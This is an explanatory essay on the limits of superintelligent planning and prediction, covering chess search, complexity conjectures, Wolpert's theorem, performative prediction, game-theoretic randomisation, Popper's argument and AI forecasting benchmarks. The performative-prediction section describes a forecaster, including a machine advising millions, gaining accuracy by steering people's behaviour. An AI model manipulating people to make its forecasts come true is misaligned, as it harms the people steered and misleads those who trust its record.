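In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that a typical chess game lasts 40 moves for each player and that each pair of moves offers about 1,000 possibilities. This gives 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, possible games, which happens to equal Lloyd's figure for the universe. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would need about 6 × 10⁶¹ years to go through them all, even at one game per operation.

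Strong play has never required this. Many different games lead to the same position, and Shannon put the number of positions at only about 10⁴³. A program can also skip most lines of play. Once it finds one reply that refutes a move, it does not have to examine the other replies to that move. With 35 possible moves per turn, looking eight turns ahead means about 2 trillion sequences, but in the best case this shortcut reduces them to about 3 million. The program then stops and estimates who is winning instead of playing to the end.

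These methods leave room for mistakes, but programs that use them play far better than people. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* puts the rating of Stockfish, a leading chess program, at about 3700, compared with a human record of 2882. The post also argues that Stockfish does not understand every position better than people do. It does not need to, because a lead of that size gives it an expected score of about 99%.

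### An experiment with Stockfish

In *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, Guinn used the chess program Stockfish to argue that extra computing power soon stops helping a planner. Guinn had Stockfish play itself and stopped each game after 20 moves, which gave 100 different positions. Stockfish then chose a move in each position repeatedly, with the search limit doubled each time. Guinn compared these choices with the three best moves from a much longer search, which covered 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) positions and took around four hours.

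At first, searching longer made Stockfish much more likely to choose one of these top three moves, but the improvement then levelled off. Stockfish was as likely to choose one of them after searching 2²³ positions as after searching 2³⁰, which is 128 times as many. Beyond about 2¹⁹ positions, each doubling changed the chosen move only about 5% of the time. Guinn concluded that exponential growth in search brings only modest gains.

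But agreement with a list of moves is a poor measure of playing strength, because it counts a losing blunder and a harmless alternative as equally wrong. Stockfish also chose the listed moves, so a move better than all three would have counted as an error. And with only 100 positions, a curve could look flat despite a difference of several percentage points.

Small differences also add up over a game. If doubling the search has a 5% chance of changing each move, it changes at least one move in about 87% of 40-move games, and one better move can decide a game. Guinn conceded that a player who finds a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60–70% of games.

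Ratings measure strength more directly. According to Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, a lead of 100 rating points means an expected score of 64%. If every doubling of search added 50 points, ten doublings would add 500 and raise the expected score against the original program to about 95%.

The experiment also kept the same program throughout, but *The New Chess World Champion* (2014) notes that chess programs had gained from better algorithms as well as from speed. In 2017 AlphaZero, a neural network program from Google DeepMind, played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing the rest, according to The Ringer (2018). AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, so AlphaZero won by judging positions better.

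Guinn knew of AlphaZero's success but argued that neural networks reach a point where more data, more training or more layers no longer help. This is often true of one network with a fixed design, but it is outdated as a general claim. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that language models' errors kept falling as model size, data and computing power increased together. Stockfish adopted a neural network that year. By autumn 2026, neural networks were solving famous open problems about computation.

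### Proved limits and conjectured ones

The halting argument and its version with a deadline are theorems, so no discovery can overturn them. Lloyd's limits hold as long as the physics behind them does. The claim that PSPACE-complete planning has no quick method is only a conjecture, though most researchers believe it. When Braverman, Schneider and Rojas wrote in 2019, nobody had proved that P and PSPACE are different.

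Two results from autumn 2026 show that conjectured limits can be wrong. The first concerns the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Since 1965 the standard method, the fast Fourier transform, had taken about n log n steps for n measurements, and many researchers suspected that no method could do fundamentally better. In October OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that needed very slightly fewer steps. Andreas Maier reported in December 2026 that on 24 November OpenAI had proved, for the standard theoretical model, that about n√(log n) operations are enough and that no method can use fewer. For a million measurements, log₂ n is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the new method could be four or five times as fast if the constant factors were equal, which they may not be.

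The second result concerns linear programming, which finds the best way to divide limited resources when costs and benefits simply add up. The planning problem with full information that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis studied can be written as a linear program. Fast methods already existed, but the number of steps they took depended on how many digits the numbers in the problem had. Researchers had spent decades looking for an algorithm without this weakness when OpenAI released one generated by AI, as Sophie Huiberts reported in November 2026.

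The Fourier transform and linear programming were both already in P. The new algorithms solve them more efficiently, but neither made an exponentially hard problem easy. A fast method for every PSPACE-complete problem would be a far bigger surprise. A superintelligence may well find many shortcuts that people have missed, but nobody can assume it would find that one.

OpenAI's November release also shows that a limit on one method need not apply to every method. The possible solutions to a linear programming problem form a many-sided shape, and the widely used simplex method moves along its edges from corner to corner until it reaches the best solution. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture was that a reasonably short route always exists between any two corners. OpenAI disproved it, so on some problems even the shortest route is impractically long. No rule for choosing the next edge can therefore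 make the simplex method quick in every case, but the new algorithm solves even these problems quickly.

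## Predicting systems that react to the prediction

A storm follows the same path whatever forecasters say, but people, companies and other machines may change their plans when they learn of a forecast. Anyone who predicts their behavior therefore also has to predict the effect of the prediction.

### A machine that does the opposite

*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. Someone enters a prediction of which light will flash next, and the box flashes the other one. No predictor, however intelligent, can enter a correct prediction. A short computer program is enough to make a counterpredictive device like this.

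Ismael writes that the philosopher Karl Popper made a similar point about classical physics in 1950, and that Michael Scriven used counterpredictive behaviour in 1965 to argue that human actions are partly unpredictable.

Even if determinism is true and the predictor knows the past and the laws of nature, it cannot enter a correct answer. The past and the laws fix which light will flash, but they also fix what the predictor enters. Suppose it always enters "green" when it cannot find a correct answer. The box will then certainly flash red, and the predictor can work this out, but entering "red" would make the box flash green. More data or computing power would not help, because the predictor already knows everything relevant.

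Ismael gives a second reason why determinism does not guarantee a perfect predictor inside the world. The laws determine a definite future only from a complete description of the present, and nobody inside the world can be sure of having one. Nothing travels faster than light, so an event here one second from now could depend on something 300,000 km away that we could not detect until the event happened. In practice this gap rarely matters, since very little at that distance affects a box on a table.

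An undisclosed forecast can still be right. A predictor who sees somebody else enter "green" can secretly write down "red" and be correct. But planners make forecasts to act on them, and their actions can reveal the forecasts. A company that secretly expects a copper shortage and buys a large stock will push up the price and alert its rivals. In Scriven's version of the puzzle, secrecy does not help because the device has the same information as the predictor and can work out the prediction. People could hardly work out the predictions of a machine that thinks much faster than they do, but a rival machine might.

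The box is easy to control even though nobody can correctly tell it what it will do. Anyone who wants a green flash can always get one by entering "red". A person who always defied predictions would be just as easy to control.

### Two predictors in the same world

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved a more general limit on any device that predicts, observes or remembers. Wolpert describes a device by its setup, which includes its program, its data and the question it has to answer, and its conclusion, which is a single yes or no. A device "infers" a quantity if, for each value the quantity could have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to "Does the quantity have this value?" The answer has to be correct in every possible history of the world in which the device has that setup.

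No device can infer its own conclusion, because it could never correctly answer the question "Will your answer be no?" Wolpert's theorem extends this to pairs of devices, which cannot both infer each other's conclusions if any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other.

1. Suppose that Bob can infer Alice's answer and Alice can infer Bob's.
2. Some setup then guarantees that Bob's answer is the same as Alice's, which makes it correct when the question is "Will Alice say yes?"
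3. Another setup guarantees that Alice's answer is the opposite of Bob's, which makes it correct when the question is "Will Bob say no?"
4. Both setups can occur together, but the two answers cannot be both the same and different.

Wolpert (2017) uses the same two characters in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*. The table shows all four possible pairs of answers.

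| Bob: "Will Alice say yes?" | Alice: "Will Bob say no?" | Who is right |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Bob |
| Yes | No | Alice |
| No | Yes | Alice |
| No | No | Bob |

The theorem assumes that both devices are part of the world they describe and that neither controls how the other is set up. If one does, the two may be able to infer each other's conclusions in this sense. The theorem assumes nothing about chaos, quantum mechanics or computing power, so it holds even in a finite, deterministic world.

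Wolpert also defined a stronger ability, in which one device can put another into any setup and correctly infer what it will then conclude. This is close to fully simulating the other device. No two devices can do this to each other, whether or not their setups are independent.

These results refute the literal version of the strong claim, since no machine inside the world can be certain of answering every question about the future. They have little effect on ordinary forecasting, because the questions a device fails on are about its own conclusions or those of another predictor. Wolpert accepts that such limits are often irrelevant in practice. The theorem also rules out only guaranteed correctness, so it does not exclude a machine that is right 99% of the time about everything a planner cares about.

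The theorem also allows prediction in one direction. Among any number of independent devices, at most one can infer the conclusions of all the others. The theorem therefore does not rule out a single superintelligence that could predict everyone else.

### Public forecasts that come true

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority and reach would change the economic activity it described (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023).

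Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied that a public forecast can allow for its own effect. Herbert Simon made the same argument about election forecasts that year. Suppose that people are less likely to vote when they expect a high turnout, and that a published forecast of p leads to an actual turnout of 0.8 − 0.5p. The forecast comes true if

p = 0.8 − 0.5p

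which gives p = 0.8/1.5, or about 0.533.

| Published turnout | Actual turnout |
|---|---|
| 60% | 50% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 55% | 52.5% |
| 53.3% | 53.3% |

Such a forecast exists whenever turnout changes continuously with the forecast, without jumps. Turnout cannot be below 0% or above 100%, so actual turnout minus the forecast is at least zero when the forecast is 0% and at most zero when the forecast is 100%. Since this difference also changes without jumps, it must be exactly zero for some forecast from 0% to 100%.

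This argument doesn't apply to the red and green box because its response jumps from one colour to the other. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* reports a similar objection, that people's reactions are rarely continuous. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives the example of school counsellors who offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of success falls below a fixed threshold. A tiny change in the prediction can then make a large difference to a student.

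The forecaster also has to know how people will respond. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that in Grunberg and Modigliani's model this includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast. Suppose turnout is 80% minus half the turnout people expect on average. If everyone believes the forecast, the forecast that comes true is 53.3%. If only half believe it and the rest expect 70%, as at the last election, a forecast of p leads to a turnout of 0.625 − 0.25p, and the forecast that comes true is 50%.

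Continuous behaviour may not guarantee that a correct forecast exists when the forecast has to give correct probabilities under many different conditions. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

### Forecasts that change what they measure

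In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues brought this problem into machine learning under the name "performative prediction". Most theory in the field had assumed that a model's predictions do not affect the data. But when a video site's model predicts that a visitor will like a video, the site displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic forecast can have the opposite effect, because drivers who hear that a road is clear may fill it.

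A common remedy is to retrain the model on the newest data. In the turnout example, this means publishing the last actual turnout as the next forecast. If the first forecast is 60%, the next three are 50%, 55% and 52.5%, each half as far from the correct forecast of 53.3% as the one before. But if turnout were 1.3 − 1.5p, the correct forecast would be 52%, and retraining from 60% would give 40%, 70% and 25%. Retraining converges on the correct forecast only when people react weakly enough to the published one.

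Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this. Retraining settles down if

εβ/γ < 1

Here ε measures how much the data shift when the model changes, β how strongly such a shift changes the slope of the model's error, and γ how sharply the error curves upwards around its lowest point. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most this factor. For the first turnout formula, with squared error, the factor is 0.5. A planner who faces a unique event can't rely on retraining, because it needs repeated attempts and the planner gets only one.

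Perdomo later showed that forecasts can be accurate on average even when the response to them jumps suddenly, if the forecaster chooses among forecasts at random. Suppose the box flashes red if the forecast probability of green is above 50%, and green otherwise. A forecaster who enters 50% or 50.1% with equal probability will see green about half the time, so the forecasts are almost exactly right on average. Perdomo proved that suitable random forecasts exist for any response, and that a learning algorithm can find them without being given the response in advance. With n observations, their average error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

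These forecasts can be accurate on average and still useless. In Perdomo's example, an event happens with probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. Forecasts chosen randomly between 0.5 and a value just above it match the event's average frequency. But their Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, is about 0.25, which is about as bad as any fixed forecast could do. A forecaster who always announced 0 would make the event happen only 1% of the time and score 0.01.

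That forecaster becomes more accurate by changing the outcome, without understanding the event any better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this "steering" and distinguish it from learning, in which the forecaster improves by finding patterns in the data as they are. A good record of public forecasts can come from either, so it does not prove foresight. A machine that advised millions of people could become more accurate by making them more predictable.

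Steering works best when people want to do what others do. Palacio-Vera calls such people "trackers" and gives bank runs as an example. Depositors will rush to withdraw their money if they all believe a forecast of a bank run, and will leave it where it is if they all believe a forecast of calm. A trusted forecaster could therefore bring about either outcome, and its success would depend more on its credibility than on knowing what people would otherwise have done.

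### Opponents who randomise

Some people have a reason to make a forecast fail. Morgenstern gave an example from a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes takes a train from London to Dover to escape Professor Moriarty, who follows in a faster one. Holmes can stay on until Dover or get off at Canterbury, the only stop on the way. If Moriarty expects Holmes to go to Dover, Holmes should get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty can foresee this and go to Canterbury, in which case Holmes should stay on. If both have perfect foresight, this reasoning never ends and leads to no decision.

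Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann resolved the problem in 1944 by letting the players choose at random. In matching pennies, the simplest case, a person secretly chooses heads or tails and a machine guesses which. The machine wins a dollar if it is right and loses one if it is wrong. If the person chooses heads with probability one half, either guess has a 50% chance of being right. The machine then breaks even on average, no matter how intelligent it is or how much data it has on the person.

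Bob and Alice are in effect playing the same game, since Bob is right when their answers match and Alice is right when they differ. If either chooses by tossing a fair coin, each is right half the time on average.

This defence works only if the choices are unpredictable. People are bad at making up random sequences, and in the 1950s Claude Shannon built a simple machine that beat them at this kind of game by looking for patterns in their choices. If a player chooses heads 60% of the time, a machine that always guesses heads has about a 97% chance of being ahead after 100 rounds. A fair coin removes this bias, but it works only if the machine cannot see how it lands or tamper with it. A computer's random number generator fails if the machine can work out its starting value.

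Randomising also does not make an unfair game fair. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave Moriarty the following points in the train story.

| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty goes to Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

Holmes's best strategy is to go to Dover with a probability of 40% and get off at Canterbury with a probability of 60%. Moriarty then averages 40 points whether he goes to Dover (0.4 × 100) or Canterbury (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50). Better prediction cannot raise this average, but Moriarty still has the advantage. If both use their best strategies, Moriarty catches Holmes 48% of the time.

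Randomising can leave an opponent with a large advantage. A guard who can watch only one of ten doors should choose it at random, so that no intruder can predict which door is guarded, but an intruder who picks any door will still get in 90% of the time. Randomising gives no protection against an opponent who sees each choice before responding, as in chess. It removes only the part of a machine's advantage that comes from guessing hidden choices, and leaves any advantage in speed, resources or number of attempts.

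### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Popper's best-known argument against predicting the future, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), does not depend on anyone trying to defeat the forecast. It has three main steps.

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what they will only discover later.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of history.

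The second step is the important one. A person who could state tomorrow's discovery in full today, with the evidence for it, would already have made it. Popper argued that no scientific predictor, human or mechanical, can predict its own future results. A machine that thinks faster may get a result sooner, but it still hasn't predicted what it will find next. The halting argument also shows that no general method can tell, for every calculation, whether it will ever produce an answer.

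The argument still allows much forecasting. In September 2026, someone could have reasonably estimated the probability that AI would soon find a faster method for the Fourier transform, but they could not have described the method without inventing it. People can often predict roughly when a discovery will come, or what would follow if it did, without knowing its content. Popper accepted that scientists can predict what will happen under stated conditions. He claimed that history is unpredictable only to the extent that new knowledge affects it.

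A superintelligence might also predict people's discoveries, because it could already have made them. A teacher who knows the answer to a puzzle can often predict what a student will find, and sometimes how long it will take. Popper's argument limits what a machine can know about its own future discoveries, so it gives little reason to think that people's discoveries would be unpredictable to a machine far ahead of them in science.

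Those discoveries would matter more as the machine became more capable. Suppose that each year of research at today's pace has a 10% chance of producing a discovery that ruins a certain plan. The plan then has a 35% chance of surviving ten years (0.9¹⁰). If research became ten times as fast, the plan would have the same chance of surviving one year. An intelligence explosion could therefore make the machine's long-range plans go out of date sooner, even as its forecasts about the existing world improved. Vinge expected people to be unable to foresee the future after superintelligence, and by this argument the machine couldn't foresee all of it either.

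A rival of similar ability would add to the uncertainty. Each machine could make discoveries that the other had not foreseen, keep them secret and randomise its choices. Wolpert's theorem implies that two independent machines could not both be sure of predicting each other's conclusions. A machine without such a rival would avoid these problems, but it would still have to plan without knowing what it had yet to learn.

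## How well AI forecasts human affairs

Much of what a planner has to predict is human affairs, such as elections, wars, prices and epidemics. In 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at geopolitical forecasting, particularly those who work in teams with simple automated tools. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that machines beat people easily at chess because human thought is slow, but that speed hardly matters in most real-world work. They expected geopolitical forecasting to have a high irreducible error, with trained people already close to it.

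Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that the prediction was not fully precise, because people have small, well-known faults that a machine might avoid, such as poor calibration. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. They also attributed irreducible error to randomness in the events themselves. For a real forecaster, this error also depends on the information available, so an AI that read more than people could forecast better than them even if both reasoned perfectly.

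### Earlier evidence from social science

Social scientists had found strong limits on prediction before language models could forecast. In 2020 Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes, including school grades, eviction and material hardship, in the lives of 15-year-olds in a long-running American study. The teams had nearly 13,000 variables on about 4,200 families, covering the years from each child's birth to age nine. The organisers scored the predictions against answers they had withheld, using R², the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for. Predicting the average for everyone scores about 0, and perfect prediction scores 1.

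The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well. Many teams tried different methods and got similarly poor results, so better methods alone would probably not have helped much with this data.

Better data might have improved the predictions. In 2024 Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the survey to find out why prediction had failed. They traced part of the error to things the survey had not measured, including events after the last round of questions. Germans Savcisens and colleagues had much richer data. They trained a neural network, life2vec, on the official records of millions of Danes, and it predicted early deaths better than simpler models did.

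How widely a post will spread on social media is also hard to predict. In 2016 Travis Martin and colleagues tried to forecast this for Twitter, using detailed data on the users, the content and past performance. Their best models explained less than half of the variation. They then simulated posts spreading through a network whose rules they knew exactly. Even slight uncertainty about a post's appeal greatly reduced the accuracy any forecaster could achieve.

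These studies concern individual families and posts, where chance has a large effect. They are weaker evidence of how well AI can predict whether a government will fall or a central bank will cut interest rates, and their models had no access to the news. Testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction requires comparing AI with skilled people on questions about world events.

### How ForecastBench works

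Most such contests use the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate an 80% chance of winning. The penalty is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the candidate wins and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if the candidate loses. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

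Like log loss, the expected Brier score splits into an irreducible part and an avoidable one. If the best possible forecast is q and the forecaster says f, it equals

q(1 − q) + (f − q)²

When q is 80%, the irreducible part is 0.16, and a forecaster who says 60% adds 0.04 to it.

ForecastBench is the best-known comparison of AI with superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate probability forecasts of world events. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president, Philip Tetlock, coined the word "superforecaster", produces it. The original version, described in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), had 1,000 automatically generated questions, with human forecasts collected on a random 200 of them. All the questions were about future events, so the answers could not have been in any AI's training data.

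Each round now has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated records of things like share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts. The other half are market questions, which come from forecasting sites and prediction markets and are more often about one-off events.

ForecastBench converts Brier scores into an index, 100 × (1 − √Brier), on which 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reported an index of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models with no special tuning. Harford noted that a score of 68.9 is much better than guesswork but much worse than omniscience. A forecaster could reach it by giving a 68.9% chance to every event that went on to happen and 31.1% to every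 event that did not.

### Likely parity in July 2026

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several language models, and has another model study their reasoning and give a final probability. The difference in accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters had a p-value of 0.41, so a gap of that size could easily have arisen by chance. The p-values for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

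AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and by July 17 some ranked above them in the early results. The Forecasting Research Institute thought market questions were in some ways a better test, because dataset questions reward looking up a lot of data, which suits a machine. Cassi's system also became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

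The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, while the AI systems answered later questions. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty, but it conceded that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It also wrote that the wide margins of error are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by human superforecasters, objected a week later in *Not So Fast* that the 2024 forecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. It also complained that some market questions were really dataset questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. This criticism is fair when applied to the claim that AI matches superforecasters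 at their best, but the results still show that AI matches skilled individuals who put in limited effort.

Another of its objections was that AI might just be copying the market. ForecastBench shows each forecaster the market price from ten days before the forecast is due, and forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with these prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) therefore tested whether any forecaster had improved on the price. Of the 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price and none did significantly better. The test allowed for the few who would look good by luck among so many.

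Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating the price. On market questions alone, copying the price would score 70.9 on the index, while the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6. Other people had singled out both before Dominus ran the analysis, so it is reasonable to use their uncorrected p-values, which were 0.017 and 0.004. This is fairly good evidence that the best people and the best AI add something to the market price, but the superforecasters' result comes from only 57 questions.

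Ordinary language models add much less. ForecastBench ran its own basic models on the same market questions with and without the market price. They scored 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always answering 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, which is less than they would have scored by copying it.

AI can still make money from markets. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a founder told the writer Scott Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. This is compatible with the benchmark results because a trader can pick the few badly priced markets out of hundreds, whereas ForecastBench scores every answer. A planner who can choose where to act has the same advantage.

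### Bots against professionals

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having people and AI answer the same questions at the same time. It selects ten professionals for their record on the site and combines their forecasts into one. It also combines the forecasts of the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions. In spring 2026 both teams answered the same 99 questions. The professionals had three days for each question, and the bots answered in the last hour and a half without seeing the professionals' forecasts.

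The head-to-head score on each question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. A negative average means the professionals did better. The last column of the table converts each average score into the probability the bots would have given the actual outcome if the professionals had given it 50%.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval | Bots' equivalent of the professionals' 50% |
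|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 44.7% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 45.7% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 41.9% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | – | 49.9% |

The intervals come from Metaculus, and the summer score comes from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The bots were no closer in mid-2025 than when the series began, but had almost caught up by spring 2026. The summer difference had a p-value of 0.935, so it is not evidence that either team was better.

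Some individual professionals still outperformed the bots. Wilson reported that the four best forecasters in summer 2026 were all human and that people took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. Adding more bots to a team did not help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08 because the weaker ones made the combined forecast less accurate.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, recalled in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that he had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026, five bots were in the top ten of the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots, including the leader. De Neufville now thinks human judgment matters less than it seemed, because people often use it in place of analysis they have no time for. An AI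 can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

According to de Neufville, AI forecasters cannot open some web pages, sometimes misapply the rules of probability, are sometimes overconfident, and miss connections that others would make. People make most of these mistakes too, and some should be easy to fix.

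### What would happen if one acted

A planner needs a different kind of forecast from the ones in these contests. To choose between two acts, it has to know what would happen after each, but it can only ever observe the result of the one it takes.

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. It can badly mislead a planner, because acts and outcomes often share a cause. Suppose demand for a company's products is weak in half of all years, and the company cuts its prices in 80% of the weak years and 20% of the strong ones. The table shows the chance that its sales will fall.

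| | Company cuts prices | Company keeps prices |
|---|---|---|
| Weak demand | 70% | 90% |
| Strong demand | 10% | 20% |
| All years, as they appear in its records | 58% | 34% |
| All years, if it always made this choice | 40% | 55% |

A price cut makes falling sales less likely whether demand is weak or strong. But sales fall more often in years with price cuts, because most of those years had weak demand. A forecaster asked "If the company cuts prices, will sales fall?" can correctly answer 58%, but a manager deciding whether to cut prices needs the causal forecasts in the last row.

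*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reported that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI about a year earlier and found it significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts whom Alexander consulted thought AI had improved since then but was still behind top superforecasters. They also suggested building causal forecasts out of many conditional ones, as the last row of the table does by treating weak and strong years separately. Ten yes-or-no factors would give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable for an AI. The method still fails if the forecaster leaves out an important factor, and nobody has published a study of how well it works.

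Researchers can check causal forecasts in a simulated world because they can run it again with one thing changed. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) used Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight. They saved games at turn 60 and gave language models a written report on the state of the world to forecast from. They then changed the saved game, for example by adding 500 gold to one civilisation's treasury, and continued it to see what happened. These first trials were demonstrations, too small to measure forecasting skill.

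A larger study from the same project, *ForecastBench-Sim: Forecasting Simulated Worlds*, followed in November. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) replayed each saved world 1,000 times with different random events to estimate how likely each outcome was. They then measured how far 24 language models' forecasts were from those estimates, instead of judging each forecast by a single result.

In one test, the models forecast an event in Freeciv, received a true fact about what would happen later in the game, and forecast again. When the fact should have changed the probability by more than five percentage points, the forecasts moved in the right direction about nine times out of ten. But the size of the change was so far off that, on average, the new forecasts were no better than the old ones. Their average squared error was 0.119, equivalent to being wrong by about 35 percentage points. A forecaster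 who ignored the fact and used the event's frequency in other games would have had an error of 0.064, and none of the models did better.

The models did better at predicting the effect of an intervention in a simulated epidemic. They were told that 25%, 50% or 90% of a population of 5,000 would receive a vaccine on day 21, and forecast the number of new infections. All 23 models that answered every question beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine, and the more capable ones were generally more accurate. But even without a vaccine, only 7 of the 24 models beat textbook epidemic equations. The equations used only information from the report the models had read, so much of the models' error was avoidable.

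Every model also overestimated the risk of unlikely disasters in a simulated city. Events such as plane crashes had an average probability of 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts were between 5% and 30%. A planner with this bias would spend too much on avoiding such disasters.

These results probably understate what the best systems could do. Lee and colleagues ran most of the models at their lowest reasoning setting, and an AI with more time and the ability to run programs could solve the epidemic equations itself. The models also saw only a summary of each world, so some of their error came from missing information. Still, skill at predicting what will happen did not automatically bring skill at predicting the effects of an action.

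### Forecasting further ahead

The contests mostly test forecasts over weeks or months. Metaculus uses questions that can be resolved within a season. ForecastBench has some dataset questions with horizons of up to ten years, but most of these have not resolved yet. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* criticizes the resolved questions for being mainly short-range ones with plenty of data.

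Older evidence from human forecasters suggests that accuracy falls quickly as they predict further ahead. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote that the experts in Tetlock's long study of political predictions were most accurate one year ahead and close to chance at three to five years. Superforecasters and AI might stay accurate over longer periods, but there is little evidence yet.

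The simulations give a rough idea of how much AI forecasts worsen over longer horizons. In the June study, Lee and colleagues found that the average Brier score on yes-or-no questions about Freeciv rose from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.264 at 210 turns, which is worse than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. When the models forecast quantities, such as the number of cities a civilisation would have, the error grew almost fivefold over the same range.

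Some of this growth was avoidable. In November, Lee and colleagues measured how much worse the models' forecasts of quantities were than forecasts giving the true range of outcomes. This gap more than doubled between turns 90 and 210, partly because the models expected the quantities to grow too little. When the models gave a figure a 25% chance of being exceeded 150 turns later, the outcome exceeded it 56% of the time. They made the same error with real data on American measles outbreaks between 1928 and 1962, where outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded such figures 82% of the time.

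### A blind spot about AI itself

Alexander wrote that the best human and AI forecasters had also underestimated AI progress every year. As an example, he cited their summer 2026 forecast of a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematics problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million-dollar prize for each.

A single miss like this does not prove much, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Repeated errors in the same direction are more serious. Another such error appeared in the Forecasting Research Institute's February 2026 survey. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, the median AI expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033. AI had roughly matched that score by July 2026.

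One possible cause is the habit of expecting little change. The standard Metaculus instructions tell bots that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo" because the world usually changes slowly. This helps with most political questions, but it leads to errors when progress is fast or speeding up. These errors tend to cluster, because an unexpected advance in AI can make many forecasts wrong at once.

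This weakness matters for long plans because, if AI transforms the economy, a ten-year forecast of prices, jobs or wars is partly a forecast of AI. A machine might know more than people about its own abilities, but it would still face Popper's problem of predicting discoveries it had not yet made.

### Why parity does not reveal the ceiling

Human-level forecasting by AI matches Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but it would also appear for a while if AI were improving steadily and about to overtake people. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander put the odds that AI forecasting would go far beyond top humans at about 70 to 30.

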